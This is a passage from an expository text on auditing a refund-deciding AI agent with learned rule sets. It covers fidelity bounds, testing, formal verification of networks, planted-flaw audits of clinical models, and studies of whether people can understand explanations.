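When the search returns a rule set, the auditor can use it to judge whether the refund agent keeps the shop's promise never to refuse a request that arrives on time. There are three claims to consider: the rules are consistent with the promise, the agent's decisions match the rules, and the agent keeps the promise. Anyone can settle the first by reading the rules. The shop cares about the third, which follows if the first two are true.

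To see how, fix a distribution of inputs and take any input on which the model violates a requirement. If the rules give the same output, they violate the requirement too. If they give a different output, the rules and the model disagree. There is no other possibility, so

P(model violates) ≤ P(rules violate) + P(model and rules disagree).

Rule A never breaks the promise and disagrees with the agent on 0.5% of requests, so the agent breaks the promise on at most 0.5% of requests. The same argument also gives a lower limit. If a rule set violates some requirement on 3% of inputs and disagrees with its model on 1%, the model violates the requirement on at least 2%.

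All the probabilities must refer to the same distribution, which is easy to forget when a requirement compares two inputs. Suppose the shop also promises that changing only a customer's address will never change the decision. Rule A doesn't mention addresses, so its predictions always satisfy this requirement. But the agent can depart from the rules on either the original request or the altered one, so the bound needs a disagreement rate for each. An auditor who measured only the original requests would find a rate of 0.5%. But if the alteration gives each customer the address of someone the shop has flagged, the agent refuses every altered request, and rule A is wrong whenever it predicts an approval.

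### Testing on fresh requests

The simplest way to estimate the disagreement rate is to draw new requests at random and compare the agent's decisions with the rules' predictions. The requests must be new because the learner chose the rules to fit the old ones. If the auditor changes the rules after a failed test, the next test needs new requests too.

Suppose 300 fresh requests produce no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n tests with no disagreement is roughly 3/n. A single disagreement in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

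A rate of 1% still allows 10,000 differing decisions in a million. The table shows what larger tests achieve.

| Fresh requests, all in agreement | Upper limit on disagreement | Chance of exposing a missing rule B | Chance of exposing a behavior found in 1 request in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 78% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The same calculation applies to the random tests that replace equivalence queries during learning, with an allowance for repeated testing. Making the limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many requests. That is practical when a program can submit them, but random testing is a poor way to look for something that happens once in a million requests.

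### Searching for disagreements

An auditor can find rare disagreements faster by constructing requests that are likely to produce them. Suppose, as before, that the shop's records contain ten relations between customers and twenty properties of a customer. The auditor starts with a request that the agent approves, such as Gus's, and adds one other person, who has one relation to the customer and one property. There are 200 combinations, and one of them gives Gus a flagged flatmate. If the agent follows its rules exactly, these 200 tests are certain to expose rule B, while 200 random requests would have a 63% chance of exposing it. The tests would also expose an equally simple rule that applied to only one real request in a million. Exposing a rule about a chain of two relations would take up to 2,000 tests.

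The auditor can also test near misses, which are requests that meet all but one of a learned rule's conditions. For rule A, these are late requests from premium customers and on-time requests from standard customers. If the agent refuses either kind, rule A may include an unnecessary condition, or the agent may be refusing for another reason.

The auditor can estimate the overall disagreement rate by counting how common each kind of request is in the log, but not from the share of constructed requests that produce a disagreement. For example, if the agent always departs from rule A when the rule would approve a request from someone with a flagged flatmate, and such requests make up 0.5% of the log, they contribute 0.5 percentage points to the disagreement rate. If the search finds no disagreements, the auditor can't estimate the rate this way, because the search may have missed the kinds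 of requests that produce them.

If a program can read the model as well as query it, the search can be exhaustive. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) does this for boosted tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many small decision trees. Its algorithm, FIPE, looks for a smaller ensemble with exactly the same behavior. It chooses one that agrees with the original on a finite list of inputs, then uses a solver to search the entire input space for a point where the two differ. FIPE adds any such point to the list and tries again, stopping when the solver proves that none exists and the ensembles are therefore equivalent. The solver answers a true equivalence query, which nobody can do when only an agent's decisions are available.

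### When the inputs change

Like the PAC guarantee, a test result holds only for the distribution that supplied the requests. If requests that only rule B explains become ten times as common because of the new branch near a university, rule A's disagreement rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. The disagreement rate can grow at most k-fold if no kind of request becomes more than k times as common, but there is no such limit when new kinds of request appear.

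Eshbaugh used California housing data to measure how a shift in inputs affects fidelity. He trained a neural network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and trained a linear model to imitate it. He measured fidelity as the share of variation in the network's outputs that the linear model reproduced. Fidelity was about 0.65 on homes from the same range and on the richest tenth, but it fell to 0.29 on the poorest tenth. An auditor who had tested only the middle range could not have known that fidelity would fall at one end but not the other.

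Once the agent is in use, the auditor can keep comparing its decisions with the rules' predictions. This takes almost no extra work, since the agent has to decide the requests anyway, and a rising disagreement rate shows that the customers or the agent have changed. However, the auditor can detect a problem this way only after the agent has started making decisions that the rules don't predict.

### Proving rules about a neural network

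A proof can cover every input in a region, however rare. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that infers rules about a network's neurons and tries to prove them. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. Prophecy works in three steps:

1. It runs the network on many inputs and records the values of the neurons in one layer, or just whether each is on or off, along with the network's output.
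2. It trains a decision tree to predict the output from these records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single output becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 4 is on and neuron 12 is off, the network answers 2."
3. It asks a solver called Marabou whether any input satisfies the rule's conditions but gets a different answer. If none does, the rule is proved.

For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Prophecy learned a rule with 12 conditions that covered 4,332 training images of the digit 5. Marabou proved this rule in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 covered 917 images, but after 20 minutes Marabou had ruled out only six of the nine other digits and had run out of time on the remaining three. The rule for 5 was easier to prove partly because its conditions concerned the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, so Marabou had little of the network left to analyze. The rule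 for 2 used the layer before that.

Each proof covers only a limited set of images. Prophecy first restricts the pixels and neurons to the ranges they took in the training images that fit the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy restricts the neurons to their values for one example, and if that fails, it does the same for the pixels. This last attempt always succeeds, but it proves only what the network does with a single image. An auditor therefore needs to know which images a proof covers as well as whether it succeeded.

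The method's first version shows the same trade-off between coverage and certainty. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) studied a network from ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to turn to avoid collisions. The network has six layers of 50 neurons. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, and all the inputs it covered received the advice "clear of conflict". The researchers proved a stricter version of this pattern within five minutes. They also proved 3,600 rules that correspond to simple regions of the input space, taking about a minute for each. Together, these rules covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about one and a half per rule. Other candidates remained unproved after 12 hours.

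Some of the proved regions translate into statements about distances, angles and speeds that a pilot could understand. In one region, the network's advice is "clear of conflict" for a range of distances, angles and speeds of the drone, but only for one exact heading and one exact speed of the other aircraft. Specialists confirmed that some of these statements were correct and new to them. Readers can't interpret the neuron rules themselves until somebody works out what the neurons respond to.

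Proved rules can still help prove a requirement that people do understand. In one case, proving directly that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region took 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues instead proved that every input in the region produces a particular neuron pattern, and that the pattern always leads to that advice. Together, the two proofs took seven minutes. The solver could not prove a harder requirement in 12 hours, but after the researchers split that requirement up using the learned patterns, no part took longer than two hours and ten minutes.

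### How large a network a solver can handle

A solver's work grows with the number of neurons that could be either on or off. Once the solver fixes every neuron's state, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which is easy. But the 300 neurons of the ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating which states are possible in a given region. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Marabou also divides the input space into parts that several processors can check at once, and it verified every ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour.

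Solvers have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest with networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. For VGG-16, solvers had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image could change its label, a much narrower question than how the network classifies images in general. The vision transformers in the contest had only two or three layers, because their designers had shrunk them to make proofs possible. A network for classifying sentences had about 4,000 weights and received each sentence as 30 numbers.

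One benchmark in the contest, LinearizeNN, requires a proof of fidelity. The network steers a taxiing aircraft, and an earlier project had approximated it with linear formulas, each for one region of the input space. The solver has to prove that throughout a region the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula's output. If a rule set had such a proof for every region, there would be no need to check it by sampling. But this network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings.

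Even a successful proof may not hold for the model as it runs on a computer, because solvers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The contest's organizers ran every proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the software, but warn that results for cases very close to a boundary may still change with the details of the calculation.

An agent built on a large language model far exceeds these sizes, and the auditor may not have access to its weights. For such an agent, Gopinath and colleagues suggest estimating how often a rule's conclusion holds when its conditions do. This is again a sampling test, and it can give misleading results. In the 2025 study, Prophecy learned rules for when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, labels pictures of cars and trucks correctly. It had 263,168 neuron values per image and fewer than 500 images.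 The rules for correct labels were right every time on the training images but only 67% of the time on new ones. The reported figures imply that CLIP labeled 100 of the 149 new images correctly, so a rule that always predicted success would also have been right 67% of the time.

### Surrogates that match exactly

Some models can be replaced with a readable one that is equivalent by design. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) convert a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, into a single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input.

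Each test in a forest compares a feature with a threshold, for example by checking whether a patient is over 60. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's prediction is the same everywhere inside a box, so the algorithm has a finite number of cases to consider. It tries each threshold as the new tree's first test, finds the best tree for each side, and stores the results so that it never solves the same region twice. When all the boxes in a region have the same prediction, that region becomes a leaf.

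Each added feature multiplies the number of boxes. With ten intervals per feature, eight features give 100 million boxes and 17 give 10¹⁷. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that comparing two single trees is easy, because a program only has to compare their leaves.

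Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep, on six datasets with 7 to 17 features. Finding the shallowest single tree equivalent to a forest took seven seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took about four minutes. A faster version of the method handled a dataset with 50 features in under a minute. Its trees were still exactly equivalent to the forests, but on the six original datasets they were at least 20% larger than necessary on average.

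The shallowest trees had 567 leaves on average, compared with 51 in all ten trees of the original forest. Many of the leaves described cases that no training example reached, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. Removing the branches that no training example used cut the average to 33 leaves and hardly changed accuracy on new data, but it also removed the guarantee. The training data can't show whether an unused branch describes an impossible patient or a rare one.

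The survey describes two newer methods that give up less. One makes a smaller ensemble match the original throughout a region chosen to contain a set fraction of the data. The other also requires the original to be confident in that region. For the refund agent, a guarantee over realistic requests would be enough. But these methods apply to tree ensembles and need access to the model's internal structure.

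### Planted flaws in clinical models

All these checks examine one rule set for one model. To learn how far to trust the method that produced the rules, an auditor can apply it to models with known behavior. Liu and Yang did this in November 2026, with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*.

They trained eight models on data from about 11,700 stroke patients. Four predicted whether a patient would die within six months, and four predicted whether the patient would be either dead or dependent on others at six months. For each model they made three copies and planted one flaw in each, for a total of 32 models. The flaws were of three kinds:

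- The model underestimated the risk for a subgroup. For a patient in that group with a true prediction of 50%, the flawed model gave 27%.
- The model reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that, for example, an impairment lowered the predicted risk.
- The risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

GPT-6 Astra could run code that returned a model's predictions, but it had no access to the weights. It audited each model three times and was not told which ones had flaws. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

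| | GPT-6 Astra | Purpose-written script |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs | 24 of 24 models |
| Checkable reports that failed the check | 655 of 1,089 (60%) | 0 of 45 |

All three misses came from one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was listed first. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. These formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, but they were long.

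The 60% failure rate overstates how much GPT-6 Astra invented. To pass the check, a sudden jump or a subgroup's deviation had to be at least a quarter as large as the average planted one. Of the 655 failed reports, 412 described something that was present but too small to pass, and 79 described something that held for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, had no support in the model. Most of the small jumps were real features of tree-based models, whose predictions always move in steps, but a hospital would still have to sort through them. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws.

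The script had an unfair advantage because the people who wrote it knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, and because its reports used the same measurements as the check. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show whether it would find an unexpected kind.

### Planting behavior to test a rule learner

The same design would work for ILP. An auditor could take an agent that follows only rule A and add rule B as a small program that changes approvals to refusals whenever the customer shares an address with a flagged person. The learner would see only the resulting decisions. With 573 random decisions and the usual description-length score, it would include rule B with a probability of at most 16%, or about four times in 24 tests at best. The auditor would then know before a real audit that the learner can miss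 rare rules.

How often the planted behavior occurs therefore matters a lot. Liu and Yang's subgroups contained between 6% and 13% of patients, at least 12 times the share of requests that only rule B explains, so their results provide little evidence about finding behavior that rare. The number of models also matters, because a method that found all 24 planted flaws could still miss up to 12% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

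Scoring also needs care. Liu and Yang counted a subgroup as found if at least half of the patients in either the reported or the planted group were in both. Suppose the ILP learner has no access to addresses and returns the rules about payment cards, phones and devices. Out of 10,000 requests, these rules cover 32 of the 50 refusals that only rule B explains, plus seven approvals. The overlap is 32/57, or 56%, so the learner would pass even though its rules don't mention addresses. A stricter score would also compare the conditions in the rules.

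The test must include models without planted behavior, or the auditor can't tell how many false rules the method produces. It also must not reveal what was planted. Before their first run, Liu and Yang found that their tool's error messages revealed the code that added the flaws, and they fixed the leak.

A wrapper around the model can test methods that use only inputs and outputs. It wouldn't fairly test Prophecy, which reads the neurons, because the planted behavior would be outside the network. A fair test would require training the behavior into the network and confirming that the network had learned it.

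### Fidelity to a mistaken model

A model can imitate a network with high fidelity and still predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the network does. In one of Eshbaugh's experiments, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs and explained 87% of their variation. A linear model trained to imitate the network reproduced 92% of the variation in its outputs but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The imitation missed only a small part of the network's behavior, but that part included what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

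On the California housing data, the network predicted prices much better than its imitation for middle-income homes. In the richest tenth, the network's predictions were so poor that the imitation did better. Fidelity was about the same in both groups, so the reversal didn't show up in the fidelity scores.

The clinical audit shows the same problem with individual rules. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients from later in the trial, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A flexible model learns some noise from its training data, so an accurate description of the model includes that noise.

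The danger is greatest when somebody treats an extracted rule as a fact about the world. The rule "the agent refuses people with flagged flatmates" matches the agent's behavior perfectly, but that gives a manager no reason to conclude that such people commit fraud.

### Rules that predict interventions

Rules can match a model's decisions without identifying what those decisions depend on, which is a more serious problem for an audit. Auditors can test for this by changing something and checking whether the rules predict the result.

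In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made this part of their definition of a faithful rule. They studied networks that receive a table of labeled rows and predict the labels of new rows. For one network, TabPFNv2, their rule is a vote among the labeled rows, weighted by how much attention the network gives each row at a particular layer. For another, TabICLv2, the rule assigns a new row to the class whose average representation is closest.

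A rule had to meet four conditions. Its probabilities had to correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy had to be within three percentage points of the network's, and its answers had to agree with the network's well beyond chance. It also had to pass an intervention test that preserved only the parts of the network the rule mentions. The rules met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2. For a third network, Mitra, a voting rule had a similar correlation, but its accuracy differed from the network's by more than three points.

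When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 give every row equal attention at that layer, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what it would get by always guessing the most common class. The rule also implied that changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should corrupt the vote, and it did. They don't claim that the rules describe the full internal computation. Later layers may contribute when there are many classes.

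The refund auditor can alter the agent's inputs, though not its neurons. The payment card rule correctly predicts 20 refusals that the agent made because of rule B. If the auditor resubmits those requests with different payment cards, the card rule predicts 20 approvals, but the agent refuses all 20 because the customers still live with someone the shop has flagged. If the auditor restores the cards and changes the addresses instead, the agent approves all 20, as rule B predicts.

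## Readability and its cost in fidelity

Rules A and B match the refund agent's decisions and predict what happens when a customer's address changes. They are useful only if readers, such as the shop's managers, can use them to work out what the agent will do. A reader's mistakes in applying the rules can easily outnumber the mistakes in the rules themselves. If the rules match the agent's decisions on 99.5% of requests but a manager applies them correctly only 90% of the time, the manager's predictions match the agent's decisions on about 90% of requests.

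### Michie's criterion

In the 1980s Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs by how comprehensible their results are as well as by their accuracy. He called a learner weak if it only improves its own performance as it receives more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner expresses it well enough that people who study its output do better on new cases than people who study only the examples.

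Researchers later turned this into a measurement:

effect of an explanation = average score with the explanation − average score without it.

Both groups study the same examples and then answer questions about new ones. A negative result means that the explanation made people's answers less accurate. The comparison group is essential because people learn a lot from examples alone. The refund auditor could give two groups of managers the same 20 logged decisions, give only one group the rules, and ask both to predict the agent's decisions on new requests.

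Comprehensibility was much harder to measure than accuracy, so most later definitions of machine learning left it out. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first demonstration of an ultra-strong learner, 30 years after Michie's proposal, in two sets of experiments with logic programs. In the first, people's understanding depended on the complexity of the program and on whether it contained anonymous predicates, like `inv` in the rule about shared houses. In the second, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples, but they correctly applied the definition that an ILP system called Metagol had learned.

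This result supports using ILP in an audit, because rule B is also relational. A manager could read the log for a long time without noticing that Cara's flatmate matters, but could probably apply the rule easily once somebody wrote it down.

### Explanations that harm

Learned rules don't always help the people who read them. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying one of nine territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into short texts with pictures.

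Participants answered 15 questions, studied nine training examples, and then answered 15 more. Everyone saw the correct answers to the training examples, but only one group saw the explanations. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were close to the average, with 29 in each group.

The group with explanations did better afterwards on positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028), but worse on those that took three (p = 0.005). The explanations made no significant difference on positions that a player could win in one move.

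Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a helpful explanation. First, the rules must be short enough to learn. The researchers assume that people search through possible rule sets much as an ILP system does, but can search only a limited number. The game's four rule templates and two predicates allow 32ⁿ sets of n rules. The researchers used participants' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate a limit of two rules (about a thousand sets) for the people recruited online and four rules (about a million sets) for a small group of students. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which means about 34 billion possible sets. People who remember only part of such a strategy may play worse than people who trust their own judgment.

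Second, applying the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem without them. The rule for winning in two moves meets this condition because players can count pairs instead of looking ahead. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty, and the player needs a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The rule for winning in one move is just to make a winning move, so it saves no effort.

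The account fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because the limits came from the same participants. Each group also had only 29 people, and earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The refund agent's two rules would fall within the lower limit. The ten rules for one of the warehouse robots would exceed both limits, though limits from a board game may not apply to robots.

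The order in which people learn rules may matter more than explanations of the rules. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people learned to merge two ordered rows of fruit and to sort a mixed row, using a balance scale to compare weights. Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). Explanations of merging, generated from learned rules, had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. A specification might likewise be easier to follow if it defined `same_address` before using it in rule B.

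### Explanations written by language models

In these studies, experts wrote the templates that turned rules into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. An ILP system first learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test divides the possible faults most evenly, because that maximizes the number it is certain to eliminate. Two models trained on code interpreted the learned program, and a more general model combined their interpretations into an explanation.

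Three language models then graded the new explanations higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. The researchers made the final selection themselves, and for one of the three tasks they had to pass over some high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit.

The analysis covered 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The score was how much information each chosen test would provide, relative to the best available test.

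The type of explanation had no significant effect on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Groups of this size would reliably reveal only a fairly large effect (about 0.6 standard deviations), so a smaller benefit is still possible.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those with the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those with no explanation (p = 0.046) or a language model's explanation (p = 0.038). The experts' explanations were shorter and simpler than the models' and focused on the main decision rule. This supports keeping explanations short, but the analysis was exploratory and each comparison included only some of the 56 people.

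The models that wrote these explanations were old by late 2026, and current ones may write better. The participants also could not ask questions. A manager could ask a current model whether the agent would refuse a particular customer, and the model could run the rules to answer. An auditor should test such help on people, because the grades from language models in this trial did not predict what people learned.

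### Reading temporal logic

Rules A and B describe single decisions. For agents that act in several steps, researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Many papers recommend it because, they claim, people can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

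A test with 62 people used signal temporal logic, which can express numbers and time limits. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, each shown as a formula, English text or a decision tree. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that met it would win the game and, if not, whether some of those plans would lose or no plan could meet it.

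On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so calling every specification valid would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to call specifications valid. They were usually right when a specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

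Neither the format nor the length of a specification had a significant effect, although participants preferred English text. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, so the test doesn't show how people would cope with much longer ones. People who knew formal logic did better on average, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The game's difficulty may explain some of these errors. However, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found frequent mistakes in a simpler test of temporal logic, which used formulas about three colored lights or the parts of a locomotive. All the participants had studied or used the logic before.

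| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

About half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 in the second misunderstood "until". The formula "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but they thought red could stay on forever. Another common mistake was to add or omit "always". Without "always", the formula "if red is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only to the first moment, but several people, including researchers, took it as a permanent rule.

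The table suggests that auditors are more error-prone when writing requirements than when reading descriptions. If an auditor mistranslates the shop's promise, even a perfect description of the agent will lead to a wrong verdict.

The bias toward calling specifications valid is especially dangerous when a manager checks rules against a promise. A manager who is asked whether the refund agent keeps its promise never to refuse on-time requests might think of a late request from a standard customer, see that refusing it doesn't break the promise, and answer yes. A program can check this more reliably by searching for an on-time request that meets the conditions of rule A or rule B. People still need to judge whether the shop should refuse someone because of a flatmate.

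Siu and colleagues also suggest showing examples next to a specification and asking readers to choose the valid specification from several. They tested neither idea. The auditor could try both by showing Cara's refusal beside rule B and asking which of the two rules can break the promise.

### Fidelity against size

These trials give reasons to keep rule sets short, but a shorter description may match the model less well. Here is the trade-off for the refund agent, counting the head of each rule as a literal.

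| Description | Literals | Fidelity on 10,000 logged requests | Expected fidelity on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 | 99.50% | 99.50% |
| Rules A and B | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Rule A and the rules about cards, phones and devices | 16 | 99.75% | about 99.75% |
| Rule A and a list of 50 refused requests | 54 | 100% | 99.50% |

In these figures, fidelity rises to 100% at eight literals and doesn't improve with further length. The longer descriptions are worse choices than rules A and B, which are shorter and more faithful. Without `same_address`, an auditor would have to trade fidelity against length.

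The list of refused requests fits the log perfectly but predicts nothing about the next request, so an auditor should plot fidelity on new data. Naming customers instead, as in `refuse(R) :- customer(R,cara).`, takes two literals per customer, or 104 in total if all 50 are different people. This list would correctly predict Cara's next refusal, but it would be wrong as soon as she moved out, and it wouldn't cover the next person to move in with Eli.

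In the clinical audit, which used real models, GPT-6 Astra's formulas for imitating the stroke models had a median of 128 terms and reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (an R² of 0.976). Liu and Yang compared these with a standard statistical formula with 42 terms, which reproduced 95.9%. With about three times as many terms, GPT-6 Astra's formulas left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, down from 4.1%.

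Comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the formulas also differ in kind. The shorter one used smooth curves for age, blood pressure and time since the stroke, and allowed only two interactions between inputs. In the longer one, GPT-6 Astra used straight segments and about 25 interactions, which it could choose separately for each model. A better choice of 42 terms might have matched the models more closely.

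The neural networks were the hardest models to imitate. The short formula reproduced 92.5% of the variation in their outputs and the long ones 94.1%. Even with the long formulas, the average error was large enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 57%. Liu and Yang describe the long formulas as testable, rather than as something a clinician can read at a glance.

An auditor could try to choose between the two descriptions by measuring how well readers predict the agent with each. Suppose managers apply rule A correctly 99% of the time when it is the only rule, but apply rules A and B together correctly only 97% of the time. Their predictions then match the agent on about 98.5% of requests with rule A alone and 97% with both rules. By this measure, the auditor should leave out rule B, and the managers would never learn that the agent penalizes people for their flatmates. Rare behavior has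 little effect on this average, as with overall fidelity, so the test should include enough requests that depend on each rule.

### Shorter rules with the same content

An invented predicate can make a description shorter without making it less faithful, if several rules use it. When the database records only who lives at which house, rule B has six literals including its head. Replacing the three literals about houses with `inv(C,D)` saves two literals, but defining `inv` takes four. The whole description would stay the same length if two rules used the predicate this way, and would become shorter if three did.

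Even when the total doesn't fall, a reader may find it easier to learn one idea at a time. In the Island Game, for example, the predicate that counts pairs lets players avoid thinking through the opponent's replies. But the first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues suggests that this benefit depends on the predicate having a meaningful name.

Another method is to state a default and its exceptions. Suppose the agent excuses late requests if the item was faulty, and the shop records six possible reasons for a return. The auditor can write:

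`refuse(R) :- late(R), customer(R,C), standard(C), not excused(R).`

`excused(R) :- reason(R,faulty).`

These rules have seven literals. Without negation, the auditor would need a five-literal rule for each of the other five reasons, or 25 literals in total. If the shop added a seventh reason, the longer version would predict approval, while the default would predict refusal. The auditor would have to test the agent to find out which is right.

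A reader of the shorter version can't tell from the first rule which requests the agent refuses and has to look up `excused`. If exceptions have their own exceptions, the reader may have to follow a long chain of definitions for a single request. Counting literals doesn't measure this effort, so the auditor would need to test both versions with readers to decide whether the shorter one is easier to read.

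### Describing only part of the behavior

The auditor can also shorten a description by limiting the cases it covers. Rule B fully describes how the agent handles requests from premium customers, since rule A never applies to them. Staff who handle only premium accounts can therefore use four literals instead of eight and still predict every decision.

A local rule set like this is helpful if it covers a group that matters to the reader, but less useful as the group shrinks. In the recipe study, a theory that covered only tiny variations on one pair could succeed by always giving the same answer.

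A partial specification covers only the behavior someone needs to check. The shop's promise concerns requests that arrive on time, so an auditor checking it can ignore late requests and again needs only rule B. If the managers later ask why so many late customers complain, the auditor will also need rule A.

Another kind of partial specification makes no prediction in doubtful cases. Suppose again that the auditor has no access to addresses. Out of 10,000 requests, the rules about payment cards, phones and devices apply to 39 that rule A doesn't cover, and the agent refuses 32 of these. The auditor can mark all 39 as "not specified" and have a person examine them. The description then makes predictions for the other 9,961 requests and is wrong about 18 of them, a fidelity of 99.8%.

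The fidelity of such a description means little without its coverage, the share of requests for which it makes a prediction. An auditor could raise fidelity to 100% by marking every difficult case as unspecified. Coverage here is 99.6%, but most of the uncovered cases are refusals made for the reason the auditor is trying to find.

A partial specification is also only as good as the choice of what to describe. If the auditor had decided in advance to describe only late requests, the specification would have omitted the agent's refusal of punctual customers with flagged flatmates. The specification should therefore state which requests it covers, so that readers don't assume the agent approves the rest.

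### Building a readable model instead

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to trying to explain opaque models. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) summarizes her argument that an explanation added afterwards is only an approximation and can be systematically wrong in ways that nobody notices. By this argument, people should instead require models that are interpretable by construction for high-stakes decisions.

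The refund agent illustrates the objection. If the auditor's rules match the agent's decisions on every request, the shop could apply the rules directly and would no longer need the agent. If they don't, managers who rely on them will sometimes be wrong about why a customer was refused. Either way, the shop would be better off writing down the policy it wants, which would probably include rule A and leave out rule B.

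Readable models can be less accurate. In Eshbaugh's experiment, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs better than a linear model trained on the same data. But linear models are only the simplest kind of readable model, and on other data a readable model may be just as accurate.

For example, Liu and Yang measured how often each stroke model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. The logistic regressions did so 79.4% of the time for both outcomes, as did a more flexible kind of readable model that adds up separate curves for the inputs and a few interactions. The ensembles of decision trees scored 79.2%, and the neural networks scored 78.9% and 79.1%. A hospital that chose a neural network here would have given up readability without improving this score.

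The objection has less force when a task involves language. No short list of rules can determine whether a customer's message contains a legal threat. The shop could still use a language model only to extract facts from messages, then apply written rules to those facts to reach a decision. Managers could then read the policy, but they would still have to test whether the model extracts the facts correctly.

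Auditors also often examine models they didn't choose and can't replace. A regulator investigating the shop needs to know what the agent has already done to customers, even if the shop agrees to use a simpler system in future. The managers can also use the extracted rules to decide which parts of the agent's behavior to keep in that simpler system.

People can still misinterpret a model that is interpretable by construction. Rudin's proposal removes the errors of approximation, but the participants who misjudged temporal-logic specifications had the exact specifications in front of them.

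### Do networks reduce to a few patterns?

The trade-off between fidelity and size would be less severe if networks followed only a few simple patterns. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) presents evidence that they do, at least for one input at a time.

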